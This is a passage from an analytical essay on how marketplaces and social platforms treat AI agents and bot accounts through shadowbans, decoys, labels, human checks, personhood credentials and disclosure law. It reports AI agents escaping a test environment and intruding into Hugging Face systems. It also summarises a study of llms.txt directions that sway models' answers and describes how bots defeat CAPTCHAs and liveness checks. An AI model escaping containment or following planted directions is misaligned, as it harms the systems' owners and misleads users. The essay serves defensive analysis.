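An abusive operator who is openly blocked learns that his tool has failed and can use this to improve it. Suppose a fraudster needs 12 versions before one gets past a marketplace's detector. If the marketplace blocks each version immediately, he can try all 12 in an afternoon. If it lets each one run but secretly hides its messages, and he waits a day for replies before trying the next, the search takes nearly two weeks. The marketplace can use that time to warn sellers and trace his other accounts.

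Cloudflare gives the same reason for its maze. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers*, it says that blocking malicious bots "can alert the attacker that you are on to them", and that the attacker then changes approach. The Next Web gave a similar reason for Reddit's shadowban, which was that spam rings would not try more complex methods if they thought their posts were visible. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem* says that disinformation networks and others who exploit recommendation systems would use an explanation as a guide to evading detection.

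Secrecy also lets a defender watch what an intruder does. An intruder who believes that decoy records are real will show what he is looking for, which addresses he connects from and what he does with a stolen password. Once he knows the records are false, he leaves or starts to mislead the defender.

These advantages are greatest against an intruder who can do serious harm quickly and has no right to be there. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company in that position has no duty to warn the intruding software, and it may learn more by watching a decoy for an hour than by cutting the connection at once. Neither point applies to a shopper whose agent sent too many questions about shutter count.

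### Who finds out

The fraudster with 12 versions doesn't have to wait a day for replies. He can open a second account, list a camera and send himself a message. If it doesn't arrive, he learns within a minute that the marketplace is hiding his messages, and the marketplace loses most of the delay that justified the secrecy.

Such checks are common. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative US survey in which 42% of users who diagnosed their own shadowban had looked for their posts from another account. Professionals can automate the check. Jaidka and her co-authors tested Twitter accounts by submitting usernames to a public website, Shadowban.eu, and anyone running a thousand spam accounts could have done the same.

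A platform can make the check harder by delivering messages to accounts that share the sender's network address and hiding them from everyone else. The operator would then need a test account on a different connection to detect the hiding, which is a minor nuisance. The platform could also demote posts slightly instead of hiding them, which no single check can reveal.

A slight demotion is also very hard for an honest user to detect. In the same survey, the evidence people relied on most often was a drop in engagement, such as views or likes (44%). Ibrahim and Girmay showed how unreliable this evidence is. In April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 political accounts every hour, which gave them 556,946 observations. When they treated every observation as separate evidence, one political side appeared to have less reach than the other, and the probability of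 so large a gap arising by chance was below 1 in 10<sup>140</sup>.

The gap was an artifact of the analysis. A video's view count changes little from one hour to the next, so the researchers had in effect counted the same evidence many times. The accounts on the two sides also differed in size and language. When Ibrahim and Girmay reduced the data to one value per account, no significant difference in reach remained on any topic, and they could rule out moderate or large suppression of one side. They could not rule out a small effect or determine whether TikTok had demoted a particular post, even with half a million observations. A camera dealer whose inquiries have fallen by a third has far less data and cannot tell whether the platform is responsible.

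Secret measures work least well against the fraudsters they are aimed at, because fraudsters expect to be caught and check whether they have been. An honest shopper has no reason to suspect the platform, and is also the most likely to use an unmodified agent that a detector can recognise.

Secrecy also affects people whom the platform never restricted. A national survey by CDT, a US digital-rights group, found that nearly one in ten social media users believed a platform had shadowbanned them. They most often blamed their political views (39%) or their positions on social issues (29%). Some were presumably wrong, but a platform that never tells users whether they are shadowbanned can't reassure them. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* found that many users who believed a platform had hidden their posts felt frustrated and thought worse of the platform.

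### Whether silence changes behaviour

Field experiments give little support for the hope that an account that gets no response will improve or leave. Grüning and Katsaros report two randomised trials on Nextdoor with 100,000 users each. In 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments after another member had reported them. This reduced views of such comments by only 12%, because many people had read them before the report. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, a classifier scored posts as soon as they appeared, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

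In both trials, members who saw less offensive content visited the site, read and posted about as much as those in the control group. They also wrote just as many offensive posts. Of 24 measures besides views of offensive content, only the average toxicity of the comments people read changed significantly, falling slightly more in the test group.

Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with an earlier study of Facebook. People became less likely to post similar comments after Facebook removed one of their comments and notified them, but merely hiding a comment had no significant effect. Grüning and Katsaros think the notice explains the difference, because people can't learn from an action they don't know about.

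The Nextdoor trials are weaker evidence for that explanation than they appear. Nextdoor assigned readers, not authors, to the two groups, so an offensive post was hidden from readers in the test group but stayed visible to the others. The trials therefore measured how people respond to seeing fewer offensive posts and did not test what happens to an author whose posts nobody else can see. The Facebook study is more relevant, although removal and hiding differed in more ways than the notice.

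It hardly matters if a spam tool's operator never learns what they did wrong, because the platform only wants to protect the recipients. But when the account is run by a delegated agent, a notice may be the most useful part of the measure. The shopper whose agent wrote to 35 sellers could tell it to write to five if she knew that 35 was too many. Under a shadowban, her agent will keep sending messages that nobody reads, and she may make the same mistake with her next agent.

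### When shadowbanning pays the platform

A platform may also have commercial reasons not to tell the account. Hojati and Nault, of the University of Calgary, modeled a social network that earns money from advertising and so benefits from having as many users as possible. Their model concerns extreme content rather than agents, but it shows how a platform can profit from secrecy.

Each user has a position x between 0 and 1 according to how extreme her posts are. She gains αx from posting, so extreme users enjoy it more, and v from reading. She dislikes reading posts more extreme than her own, and if the platform moderates her posts, she bears a cost c. If the platform removes posts above some threshold, users know the rule, and everyone above the threshold leaves. If it shadowbans those posts, users can only guess. They believe with probability θ that the platform is shadowbanning, and for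 a user above the threshold the expected benefit of joining is

(1 − θ) × [αx + v − (1 − x²)/2] + θ × (v − c).

The term (1 − x²)/2 is her displeasure at reading everything more extreme than her own posts. She joins if the total is positive. When θ is low, many users join and write posts that nobody will ever see, and the platform shows these users advertisements. Milder users join too, because they expect to see somewhat less extreme content.

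With invented values of 0.5 for α, 0.2 for v, 0.6 for c and 0.3 for θ, the platform in the model attracts 58% of potential users if it doesn't moderate, 63% if it removes extreme posts and 69% if it shadowbans them. Shadowbanning loses its advantage over removal once θ reaches (v + α)/(c + α), about 0.64 here, because at that level of suspicion everyone above the threshold stays away.

Shadowbanning serves users less well than it serves the platform. Users are better off with it than with removal only if their suspicion is moderate and they care more about reading than posting, and they are never better off with it than with no moderation. In a version of the model where more extreme users are more suspicious, users as a group are always worse off with shadowbanning than with either alternative. In another version, shadowbanned users grow more suspicious with experience, which gives the platform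 less reason to keep shadowbanning. When the detector makes mistakes, the platform's decision depends on the detector's accuracy.

The extra profit in this model comes from people who would leave if they knew what the platform was doing, not from stopping evasion. A marketplace therefore earns no such profit from a fraud tool, which sees no advertisements and which it wants to remove, but it could profit from an honest seller who pays monthly fees while her listings are hidden. Hojati and Nault also mention that shadowbanning leads to fewer appeals. This saves a platform money whether its decisions are right or wrong, so a low number of appeals against covert measures isn't evidence of accuracy.

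### Misleading the person behind the agent

When a platform deceives an agent, the false information also reaches people. Suppose the marketplace drops the shopper's 35 messages. Her agent tells her that no seller replied, so she concludes that cameras under $500 sell too fast and raises her budget to $650. One of the sellers, who has had no inquiries all week, lowers his price. Both followed the rules, and neither knows that the platform influenced their decisions.

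A decoy can do more harm. If a shopper's agent finds a fake listing for a camera at $430, she may turn down a real one at $460 while waiting for a reply. A fraudster who finds the same listing loses a few minutes of computer time.

Someone who uses a browser herself can look at the page again or ask a friend to open it, but someone who relies on an agent usually sees only a summary. The agent could compare its copy of a page with one fetched under an ordinary browser's name, as Chen and colleagues recommend to companies whose AI answers questions from web pages. This works for public pages, but not for messages, search results or anything else that depends on being logged in to the account.

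Telling an agent to be sceptical doesn't solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues collected 66 directions from llms.txt, a public file in which some sites address AI models directly, for example to say which products to recommend. They then asked six models questions that the directions might affect. The models' answers agreed with the directions 56.9% of the time when the directions were present and 50.0% of the time without them. Warning the models that web content was untrusted lowered both figures but left nearly the same gap, 53.5% against 46.8%. The effect is small, but the sites published these directions openly, and a platform that wrote text to mislead agents would probably try harder.

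### Hidden changes aimed at rival agents

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superplatforms Are Strategically Compelled to Counteract AI Agents* that agents threaten platforms that depend on advertising, and they expect large platforms to try such tactics. Charging for official data connections doesn't stop an agent that clicks through the ordinary pages, so a platform may be tempted to interfere with those pages. Lin and colleagues present this as a forecast and say they do not endorse it.

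They classify the possible countermeasures by four features:

- **Goal.** The platform could prevent the agent from finishing its task, so that the user gives up and returns to the site. Or it could steer the agent towards products the platform wants to sell.
- **Knowledge.** The platform doesn't know which model the agent uses or what the user asked for. It sees only what the agent does on the page.
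- **Visibility.** People must not notice the interference. Because the platform can't reliably tell agents from people, it would have to show everyone the same altered page.
- **Timing.** The platform can act only while the agent is reading a page or carrying out an action, since it has no part in training the agent.

These conditions conflict. A change has to be strong enough to confuse many different agents, yet too subtle for a person to see, and it has to survive every redesign of the site. Changes described as invisible also tend to be invisible only to sighted people. If a platform hid misleading text in a page's code, a screen reader might read it aloud to a blind customer.

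Lin and colleagues would judge such measures by whether they narrowly target a risk the platform can demonstrate, much as Pattison and colleagues judge other restrictions. Lin and colleagues consider hidden interference with legitimate agents hard to defend on that test, especially if the platform exempts its own agent. But outsiders can apply the test only if they discover the interference.

### How often sites treat agents differently

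Chen and colleagues devised a way to detect some of this undisclosed treatment. They requested the same page repeatedly with identical software, changing only the name it gave in the user-agent string. Because pages can change between visits anyway, they fetched each one as Chrome at the start, at the end and at a random moment within a one- or two-minute window. They counted an agent's copy as altered only if it differed by more than the Chrome copies usually differed from one another.

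Without this precaution, a simple comparison of the text would have flagged 7.2% of sites for treating one Chrome visit differently from another. With the correction, the figure was 0.9%, and the method still found 97% of the differences that the researchers had planted on test pages.

In October 2026, they applied it to a list of the 10,000 most popular web domains. Many of these serve no ordinary pages or lead to the same site as another domain, which left 4,705 distinct sites. A visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it opens a page for a user, received the same page as Chrome on 74% of these sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%.

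| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, fetched once more | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot, used by Google's search engine | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Sites thus refused an unknown bot much less often than one with a famous name, probably because famous names attract impostors. The researchers were using those names falsely too, since their requests came from a university and not from OpenAI or Anthropic. When they asked Anthropic's real software to fetch 180 pages that sites had refused to their imitation of Claude-User, it received 77% of them, and sites blocked it on only 2%. In most of the remaining cases, Anthropic's software itself declined to open the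 page. Proof of identity would therefore prevent many of these refusals, but an independent developer who names her agent honestly has no such proof to offer.

Cloudflare and Akamai, which deliver and protect other people's websites, handled 49% of the sites but 75% of the refusals of AI names. Sites behind Akamai refused the unknown bot 32% of the time and ChatGPT-User 45% of the time, which suggests a general rule against bots. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the unknown bot only 0.9% of the time but ChatGPT-User 27% of the time, which suggests a rule about AI names. E-commerce and travel sites were stricter than average, with 29% and 37% of them refusing agents that fetch pages for users. Among less popular sites, 8% to 11% refused such agents.

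Most refusals did not appear in any published policy, and 62% of the sites whose robots.txt excluded a user's agent served it anyway. An agent's developer therefore can't tell from a site's public rules whether the site will let the agent in.

An unannounced refusal is still different from deception. In 82% of refusals of AI names, the site returned an explicit "forbidden" code, which an honest agent can report to its user. In another 4%, the site asked for payment. In 7%, the site never answered, which is closer to a covert measure because it looks like a broken website.

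Deception was rare, and most altered pages were shorter or simpler versions that sites also gave to the unknown bot. The researchers checked the suspicious passages by hand and found four sites that addressed AI systems in text that browsers did not receive. Two offered documentation for coding agents and one an introduction for AI readers. Only the fourth, the news publisher that inserted a bank's sponsored copy, was plainly trying to influence what agents told their users.

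These figures probably understate covert treatment on platforms where people hold accounts. The researchers never logged in, skipped shopping carts and search pages, and read only text, so they would have missed a changed photograph. They also sent each site at most one request every two seconds, which is unlikely to trigger a trap like AI Labyrinth that responds to bad behaviour. They could not have detected a marketplace that hides messages from suspected agents. Researchers would need pairs of accounts that write to each other, or access to the platform's records, to find that.

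### Keeping secrecy narrow and short

A platform that still wants to act covertly can limit the damage by choosing measures that honest accounts are unlikely to trigger. A false password meets this standard well, a hidden link with a nofollow tag meets it fairly well, and an invented listing doesn't meet it at all. The platform can also avoid deceiving other people, for instance by withholding a suspicious message rather than rewriting it.

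The other safeguard is a time limit on the secrecy. Secrecy is most useful in the first hours, before a determined operator has checked from a second account, while the harm to an honest user grows the longer it continues. The marketplace could hold the camera account's messages for a day while it looks into two complaints from sellers. It would then either release the messages or tell the owner that it had stopped them, which EU law may require anyway. An honest owner would have lost a day and could write to the sellers again.

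## Act openly: labels and checks for a human

The marketplace could deliver the camera account's messages with a note saying they may be automated, or hold the next message until the owner shows that a person is present. Neither response relies on fooling anyone, so it doesn't matter if a fraudster checks from a second account. But a label helps only if it is accurate and readers understand it, and a check helps only if passing it establishes something the marketplace needs to know.

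### What Reddit, X and Instagram do

Under a scheme Reddit announced on March 25, 2026, developers register their automated accounts, which then carry an [App] label. According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as apps and encourages people to keep separate accounts for automation and personal use.

An undeclared account that shows signs of automation may have to prove that a human is behind it. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that such checks would be rare and limited to accounts that seemed "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The first tests were passkeys and Face ID, and Reddit may restrict an account that fails. PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) describes two more demanding options, an outside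 biometric service such as World ID, which scans people's eyes, and a government ID, which Reddit would request only where the law requires it.

Reddit also counts other users' accusations as evidence of automation, so a hostile group could get someone checked by repeatedly calling her a bot. Huffman's post mentioned no specific safeguard against this. The announcement's main figure, an average of 100,000 accounts removed a day, covers Reddit's existing removal of bots and spam, not the new checks.

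In October 2026, X introduced a "liveness check" for accounts that show what it calls "unusual or automated-looking activity" (quoted in MediaPost's *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). According to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026), the owner must then submit a selfie video or use Face ID or Touch ID, and X plans to also accept a hand wave on camera.

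X has had good reason to check suspected accounts before suspending them. In March, a bug in a new spam filter wrongly flagged accounts for about 12 hours, and X's head of product said it had reinstated 99% of those affected (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Some of the people who complained of suspensions said they had only liked posts, reposted or scrolled. A check would have given them a quick way to avoid suspension. Google took a similar approach in November, when it expanded text-message checks to prevent automated account bans (Dent, 2026).

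Instagram's scheme, announced on August 31, 2026, uses a label but no check for a human. The owner of a profile that features an AI-generated person must add an "AI-generated profile" label. Instagram looks for unlabelled profiles of this kind and notifies their owners. It leaves an unlabelled profile up but stops recommending it in Reels, Explore and people's feeds, which makes it much harder to gain followers. The owner can restore the recommendations by adding the label or winning an appeal. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (2026) notes that owners who add the label voluntarily lose no reach. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that an earlier version of the label, introduced in May as "AI creator", did not affect distribution either, and that Instagram had not yet threatened those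 who omitted it.

This rule concerns the person shown on the profile, who may not exist, rather than who or what runs the account. *Instagram cracks down on AI influencers pretending to be real people* (Lacsina, 2026) describes a network of more than two dozen accounts that appeared to show AI-generated young men and promoted a dating app, some of them by direct message. The label would be the same whether marketing staff or an agent sent those messages.

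| Account | Reddit's [App] label | Instagram's "AI-generated profile" label |
|---|---|---|
| A person posts text that a chatbot wrote | No | No |
| An agent posts unattended for a real person, under her own photographs | Yes, if she registers it or Reddit spots it | No |
| Staff type every message for an invented, AI-generated model | No | Yes |
| A volunteer moderator writes by hand but uses a script for routine chores | Possibly | No |

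None of the three companies seems to have published how many honest people its scheme flags, or how many of those people fail to clear themselves. Without those numbers, outsiders can judge the design of the schemes but not their accuracy.

### Labels that the operator declares and labels that the platform infers

When a developer registers a bot, the label comes from someone who knows how the account works. But operators can leave the label off, and fraudsters have good reason to. X requires developers to label automated accounts, but it also requires them to use its official data connection and bans browser automation. A shopper-style agent that works through the browser therefore can't comply just by labelling itself.

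An inferred label is the platform's guess, but readers may take it as fact. Social Media Today quotes Huffman as saying of the [App] label, "you know you're interacting with a machine, not a person". But PPC Land reports that a human moderator who runs a script for repetitive tasks could receive the label even if she writes every comment in an ordinary browser. Huffman acknowledged the difficulty and indicated that Reddit would try to distinguish fully automated accounts from those where a person keeps meaningful control.

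An automation detector is better suited to labelling accounts than to catching abuse. If the earlier marketplace with 1,000,000 accounts put an "automated" label on every account its detector flagged, 91% of the labels would be correct, but the other 9,000 would be on accounts run by people.

That mistake can do the person a lot of harm. Because of the label, others may ignore her arguments, refuse to trade with her or report her again, and if she denies being a bot, they would expect a bot to do the same. One Reddit user cited by PPC Land said that Instagram had wrongly flagged her account as automated and that sending videos of herself had not got it back.

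A platform can reduce the harm by asking the owner privately before it labels her publicly. It can also word the label to match the evidence. For the camera dealer's saved question, the marketplace could defend the label "This message may have been sent automatically", but "this account is a bot" is false.

### How people respond to a labelled bot

Experiments suggest that a label can change people's behaviour a great deal, at least when they deal with the bot directly. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. When the chatbot didn't disclose what it was, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Customers who were told also ended the calls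 sooner and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), people played a repeated game in which both players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. People cooperated more with bots than with other people, but this difference disappeared when the researchers told them that their partner was a bot. They didn't overcome this bias even after many rounds with a cooperative bot. In a study of emotional support, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) similarly found that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but labelling the replies as AI-written reduced the effect.

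Honest operators lose something by declaring their agents, so many won't unless the marketplace offers something in return, such as a higher message limit. A wrong label also costs a person sales. If buyers reacted to a camera dealer mislabelled as an agent only a quarter as strongly as the customers in the sales experiment did, he would lose a fifth of his sales. The reaction may well be weaker now, because the sales calls took place years before most people had used an AI assistant.

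Labels seem to do less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments for public policies. Some messages were labeled as written by an AI expert, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. The messages moved support for the policies by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although almost everyone believed them. Perhaps people care who is speaking when they have to trust the other party, but can weigh an argument without knowing its author. Labels therefore probably won't make automated political campaigns much less persuasive. A label on each account also doesn't show readers that 500 accounts belong to one operator.

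### What a missing label suggests

Readers who get used to seeing bots labelled may conclude that an unlabelled account belongs to a person.

Researchers have tested this most clearly with fact-checks. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false headlines and asked which they would share. When no headlines carried warnings, people said they would share 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, people said they would share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unmarked false ones. Some readers evidently assumed that fact-checkers had checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong.

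Readers may make the same inference about accounts and assume that one without a label belongs to a person, although they may have firmer ideas about who is human than about what is true. Whether the assumption is justified depends on how complete the labels are. In the example marketplace, one account in ten belongs to an agent. If the marketplace labels everything its detector flags, only 0.6% of the unlabelled accounts belong to agents, so a reader who takes them for people will rarely be wrong. If it relies instead on declarations, and a tenth of the delegated agents and none of the abusive ones declare themselves, agents still make up 9.3% of the unlabelled accounts, including all the abusive ones. Readers who trust unlabelled accounts more because others are labelled are then trusting a group that is hardly safer than before.

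Pennycook and colleagues found that the effect disappeared, and even reversed slightly, when true headlines carried a "verified" mark. Readers could then see that an unmarked headline had not been checked. By analogy, a platform could label bots and also mark the accounts of people who have passed a check. Marking accounts can go wrong, as the history of X's blue checkmark shows.

### A checkmark that misled people

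Twitter originally gave the blue checkmark to well-known accounts after confirming who was behind them. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, anyone could get one by paying for a subscription. Xiao and Mayer (2023) surveyed 299 people chosen to represent the US population and found that more than half misunderstood what the blue check required. Over 80% misunderstood the new gold and grey checks.

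On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a platform had broken the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. One of the three violations concerned X's checkmark. The Commission found that X called accounts "verified" without meaningfully checking who was behind them, which made it harder for users to judge whether an account was authentic and exposed them to impersonation and scams. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

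The act doesn't require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to deceive users through the design of their services. The Commission treated X's claim to have verified users, when it hadn't, as this kind of deception. An open measure can therefore mislead readers, just as a covert one can mislead the account holder.

A badge for people who have passed a human check could cause the same problem. If the marketplace labeled an account "verified human" after one fingerprint prompt, sellers would probably think a person was writing to them, but the shopper might have touched the sensor in May and let her agent write every message since. The marketplace could instead use the label "Owner confirmed presence on May 3", which is clumsier but accurate.

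Facebook introduced a free "Facebook Verified" badge in September 2026. In *Meta’s new “Facebook Verified” badge*, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) welcomed the badge as evidence that platforms can offer verification without charging. But they considered it inadequate and asked the UK regulator, Ofcom, to set standards for how robust such schemes must be. Common standards would also help readers, who shouldn't have to learn a different meaning for the checkmark on each site.

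### How passkeys, face scans and CAPTCHAs work

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys. The private key stays on the user's device or in her password manager, and the platform keeps the matching public key. To run a check, the platform sends a random number. The device asks the user for a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, then signs the number with the private key, and the platform verifies the signature with the public key. The fingerprint or face scan never leaves the device, and the platform receives only the signature and a note that the device requested and received a person's action.

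That note is only as reliable as the software that writes it, and developers can build a program that holds passkeys and reports a touch that never happened. A platform can demand proof that the key sits in approved hardware, but many consumer passkeys don't supply it, and requiring it would exclude people whose password managers don't provide it. An ordinary prompt therefore stops an agent that has no access to its user's device, but not an operator who writes his own passkey software.

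A selfie video goes to the platform or its contractor, whose software looks for signs of a live face. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines the aim as deciding whether a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor. An attacker can hold a photograph, mask or screen up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed an AI-generated video directly into the app. The second method defeats a test that looks only for flat edges or screen reflections. X's hand wave requires less personal data than a face video, but a video generator can presumably produce a waving hand too.

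Testers separately measure the share of attacks the system accepts and the share of genuine people it rejects. As with agent detectors, neither figure means much without the other.

Some face scans also compare the face with a known one. Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?* explains that the company converts a video selfie into numbers that represent the face and compares them with numbers derived from the account owner's profile photos. This can show that the right person has returned to the account, which a liveness test alone can't.

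CAPTCHAs are the weakest of the common checks. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) compared 1,400 people, who each tried ten puzzles, with published bot attacks. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, while the best bots took under a second and got 99.8% right. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer used image-recognition models to solve every one of Google's "select all the traffic lights" puzzles they encountered. They also found that Google relied heavily on cookies and browsing history to decide whom to challenge, so part of the test had little to do with the puzzle.

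General-purpose agents took longer to catch up on puzzles that need dragging, counting or several steps. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested 20 types of these puzzles. People solved 93.3%, and the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. Much stronger models have replaced o3 since its release in April 2025, so 40% is best read as a minimum for current agents. When Fayolle and colleagues tested agents in early 2026, some got past every defence on the test sites, including the CAPTCHAs.

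Spammers don't need a capable model to get past a CAPTCHA. By 2010, services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs were already selling answers for about a dollar per thousand. A CAPTCHA can therefore delay a well-behaved shopping agent, which may stop and ask its user to solve it, more than a fraud tool that buys the answer.

### How a credential can prove "one person" without a name

One person can pass a passkey, face scan or CAPTCHA check for many accounts. Huffman acknowledged this limit of passkeys in his post. A platform that allows only one account per person, or that worries about one operator running thousands, needs a check that can detect when the same person verifies more than one account.

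Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024) describe such a check in *Personhood credentials*. An issuer, such as a government or private body, gives each person at most one credential. The person can then use it on many sites without revealing her name or letting them link her accounts. World ID, which Reddit is considering, is an existing system of this kind.

A typical design works as follows:

1. The issuer confirms that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already hold one of its credentials. World ID does this with an eye scan, and other issuers could use an official document or an appointment in person.
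2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number s. The issuer adds a scrambled version of s to a public list and never sees s itself.
3. When she joins a site, her phone computes a code n = H(s, site), where H is a function that anyone can compute forwards but nobody can feasibly reverse.
4. The phone sends n with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that n comes from a secret on the issuer's list. The site can't tell which entry on the list it is.

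If the same person tries to open a second account on the marketplace, her phone produces the same n, so the marketplace sees that she already has an account. Her phone produces a different n for Reddit, and the two companies can't match the codes even if they cooperate. The issuer knows that she has a credential but can't see where she uses it.

The limit of one credential per person applies to each issuer separately, so a determined person could open three accounts on a site that accepts three issuers. Accepting only one issuer would prevent this but give that issuer the power to shut people out. Adler and colleagues therefore recommend several issuers and treat concentration of power as one of the main risks.

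A credential also makes a mistaken ban much worse. The marketplace wants to stop banned spammers from returning with new accounts, but the credential would also stop an honest seller whom it banned by mistake. At present she could open another account and start again. A platform that adopts personhood credentials therefore needs to be more certain before it bans anyone, or to make its bans expire.

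### What passing a check shows

Huffman was right that Face ID, the simplest test, "just proves there's a person there" (quoted by Lakhani). It shows that a person was present, or appeared to be, when the platform asked, but not that this person owns the account, wrote the earlier posts, or will write the next one.

This may be enough for Reddit, which says it wants a real person behind each account. Engadget reports that it has no plans to crack down on AI-written posts that people share. A forum that wants its members to write their own words needs something else, because these checks can't show who wrote a post. Even if a bereavement group required a daily face scan from every member, members could still post condolences written by a chatbot.

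A check is more useful when the platform ties it to an action. Suppose the marketplace shows the camera account's owner the 35 messages and asks her to approve them with her passkey. It can derive the number that her device signs from the text of those messages, so that the signature is valid only for that text. She may approve without reading, but she can no longer say that her agent wrote to the sellers without her knowledge. If the marketplace limits agents to reading listings and sending approved messages, proof of her approval is much more useful to it than proof that a human is present.

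Passing also shows nothing about honesty, since human fraudsters can pass too. The check makes fraud slower or more expensive, but how much depends a good deal on the type of check. For the 5,000 accounts in the election example, CAPTCHAs would cost the operator $5 at a dollar per thousand. Passkey prompts at ten seconds each would take one person about 14 hours, or almost no time with software that fakes the touch. If the platform required a personhood credential for each account, the operator would have to find 5,000 people willing to lend theirs. At a hypothetical price of $20 each, that would cost $100,000, which would deter most spammers, though perhaps not a government trying to influence a vote.

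### Rented accounts, excluded people and stored faces

FACEIT's *Verification Selfie Recheck FAQ* says the gaming platform asks some players for a second face scan because people buy already verified profiles or use someone else's identity for a second account. The recheck compares the player with the person who passed the first time. This catches a buyer, but it requires the platform or its contractor to keep a record of the original face.

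Face scans would not catch someone who rents out an account and stays available to complete them. A platform also could not easily distinguish renting from honest delegation, because in both cases the verified person has let something else operate the account. The difference is who gives the instructions, which a face scan doesn't reveal.

Checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. A selfie video requires a working camera and may be hard for a blind person to frame or for someone with a facial difference to pass. Passkeys are easier for most people, since a PIN usually works in place of a fingerprint or face scan, but they are hard to use on a shared library computer. Visual CAPTCHAs exclude blind users unless there is an audio version, which many people find harder. A personhood credential may require travel to a scanning centre or a document that a refugee doesn't have. Behavioural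 detectors may wrongly flag many of the same people, who could then face more checks and fail more of them. Offering a choice of two or three checks helps, although fraudsters will choose the easiest.

The checks differ just as widely in how much privacy users give up. With a passkey or Face ID, the platform receives no image. With a selfie video, the platform or its contractor receives a recording of the user's face, and she can't change her face after a leak as she could a password. Huffman called government ID the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option, and Reddit says it will design its checks so that it never receives anyone's real-world identity. Many Reddit users were not persuaded, and several said they would leave if ID became compulsory. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project behind World ID, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting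 eye scans there for up to three months.

Someone who writes under a pseudonym about an abusive ex-husband or a repressive government may have good reason to refuse a check that carries even a small risk of exposing her. A platform that treats refusal as proof of automation would silence her along with the bots. It would be fairer to restrict only the activity that raised the suspicion. The marketplace could stop the camera account's mass messages until the owner completes a check, but let her keep reading listings and finish purchases already started.

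### What disclosure laws require

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. A provider can leave it out when the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

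Suppose a shopper in Lyon sends an agent to question camera sellers, and it writes to them as though it were her. The sellers are then dealing with an AI system, which isn't obvious from a question about shutter count. The company that provides the agent has the duty to inform them, not the shopper or the marketplace, which only carries the messages. A marketplace that offers its own agent is a provider and has the duty for that agent. The camera dealer's saved-message script isn't an AI system, so nobody has to disclose it under this article.

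Article 50 separately requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events. It is debatable whether the definition covers an invented influencer who looks like nobody in particular, so Instagram's label may go further than this duty. People who use AI only for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, but an influencer who earns money from a profile is not.

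California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It forbids using a bot to communicate with a person in California with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to deceive them about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote. A user who clearly discloses that the account is a bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person, so an account that a shopper and her agent take turns using could fall outside it. An agent that asks honest questions without mentioning that it is software would probably not break the law.

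The Californian law expressly places no duty on online platforms. The EU's DSA comes a little closer. It requires the largest platforms to reduce the serious risks their services create, and it lists prominent markings on deepfakes among the measures they may take. Neither law requires a marketplace to find out which of its accounts are automated or to label them. If a marketplace chooses to label them, the DSA's ban on deceptive design applies to what the labels tell people, as it did to X's checkmark.

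## Let agents identify themselves: signatures, delegation credentials and registries

With labels and human checks, the platform has to work out for itself what an account is. A delegated agent could supply much of the evidence by proving which software it is, who authorised it and what they authorised it to do. Engineers and researchers have designed several methods for this, which prove quite different things.

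### Why a name or an address is weak evidence

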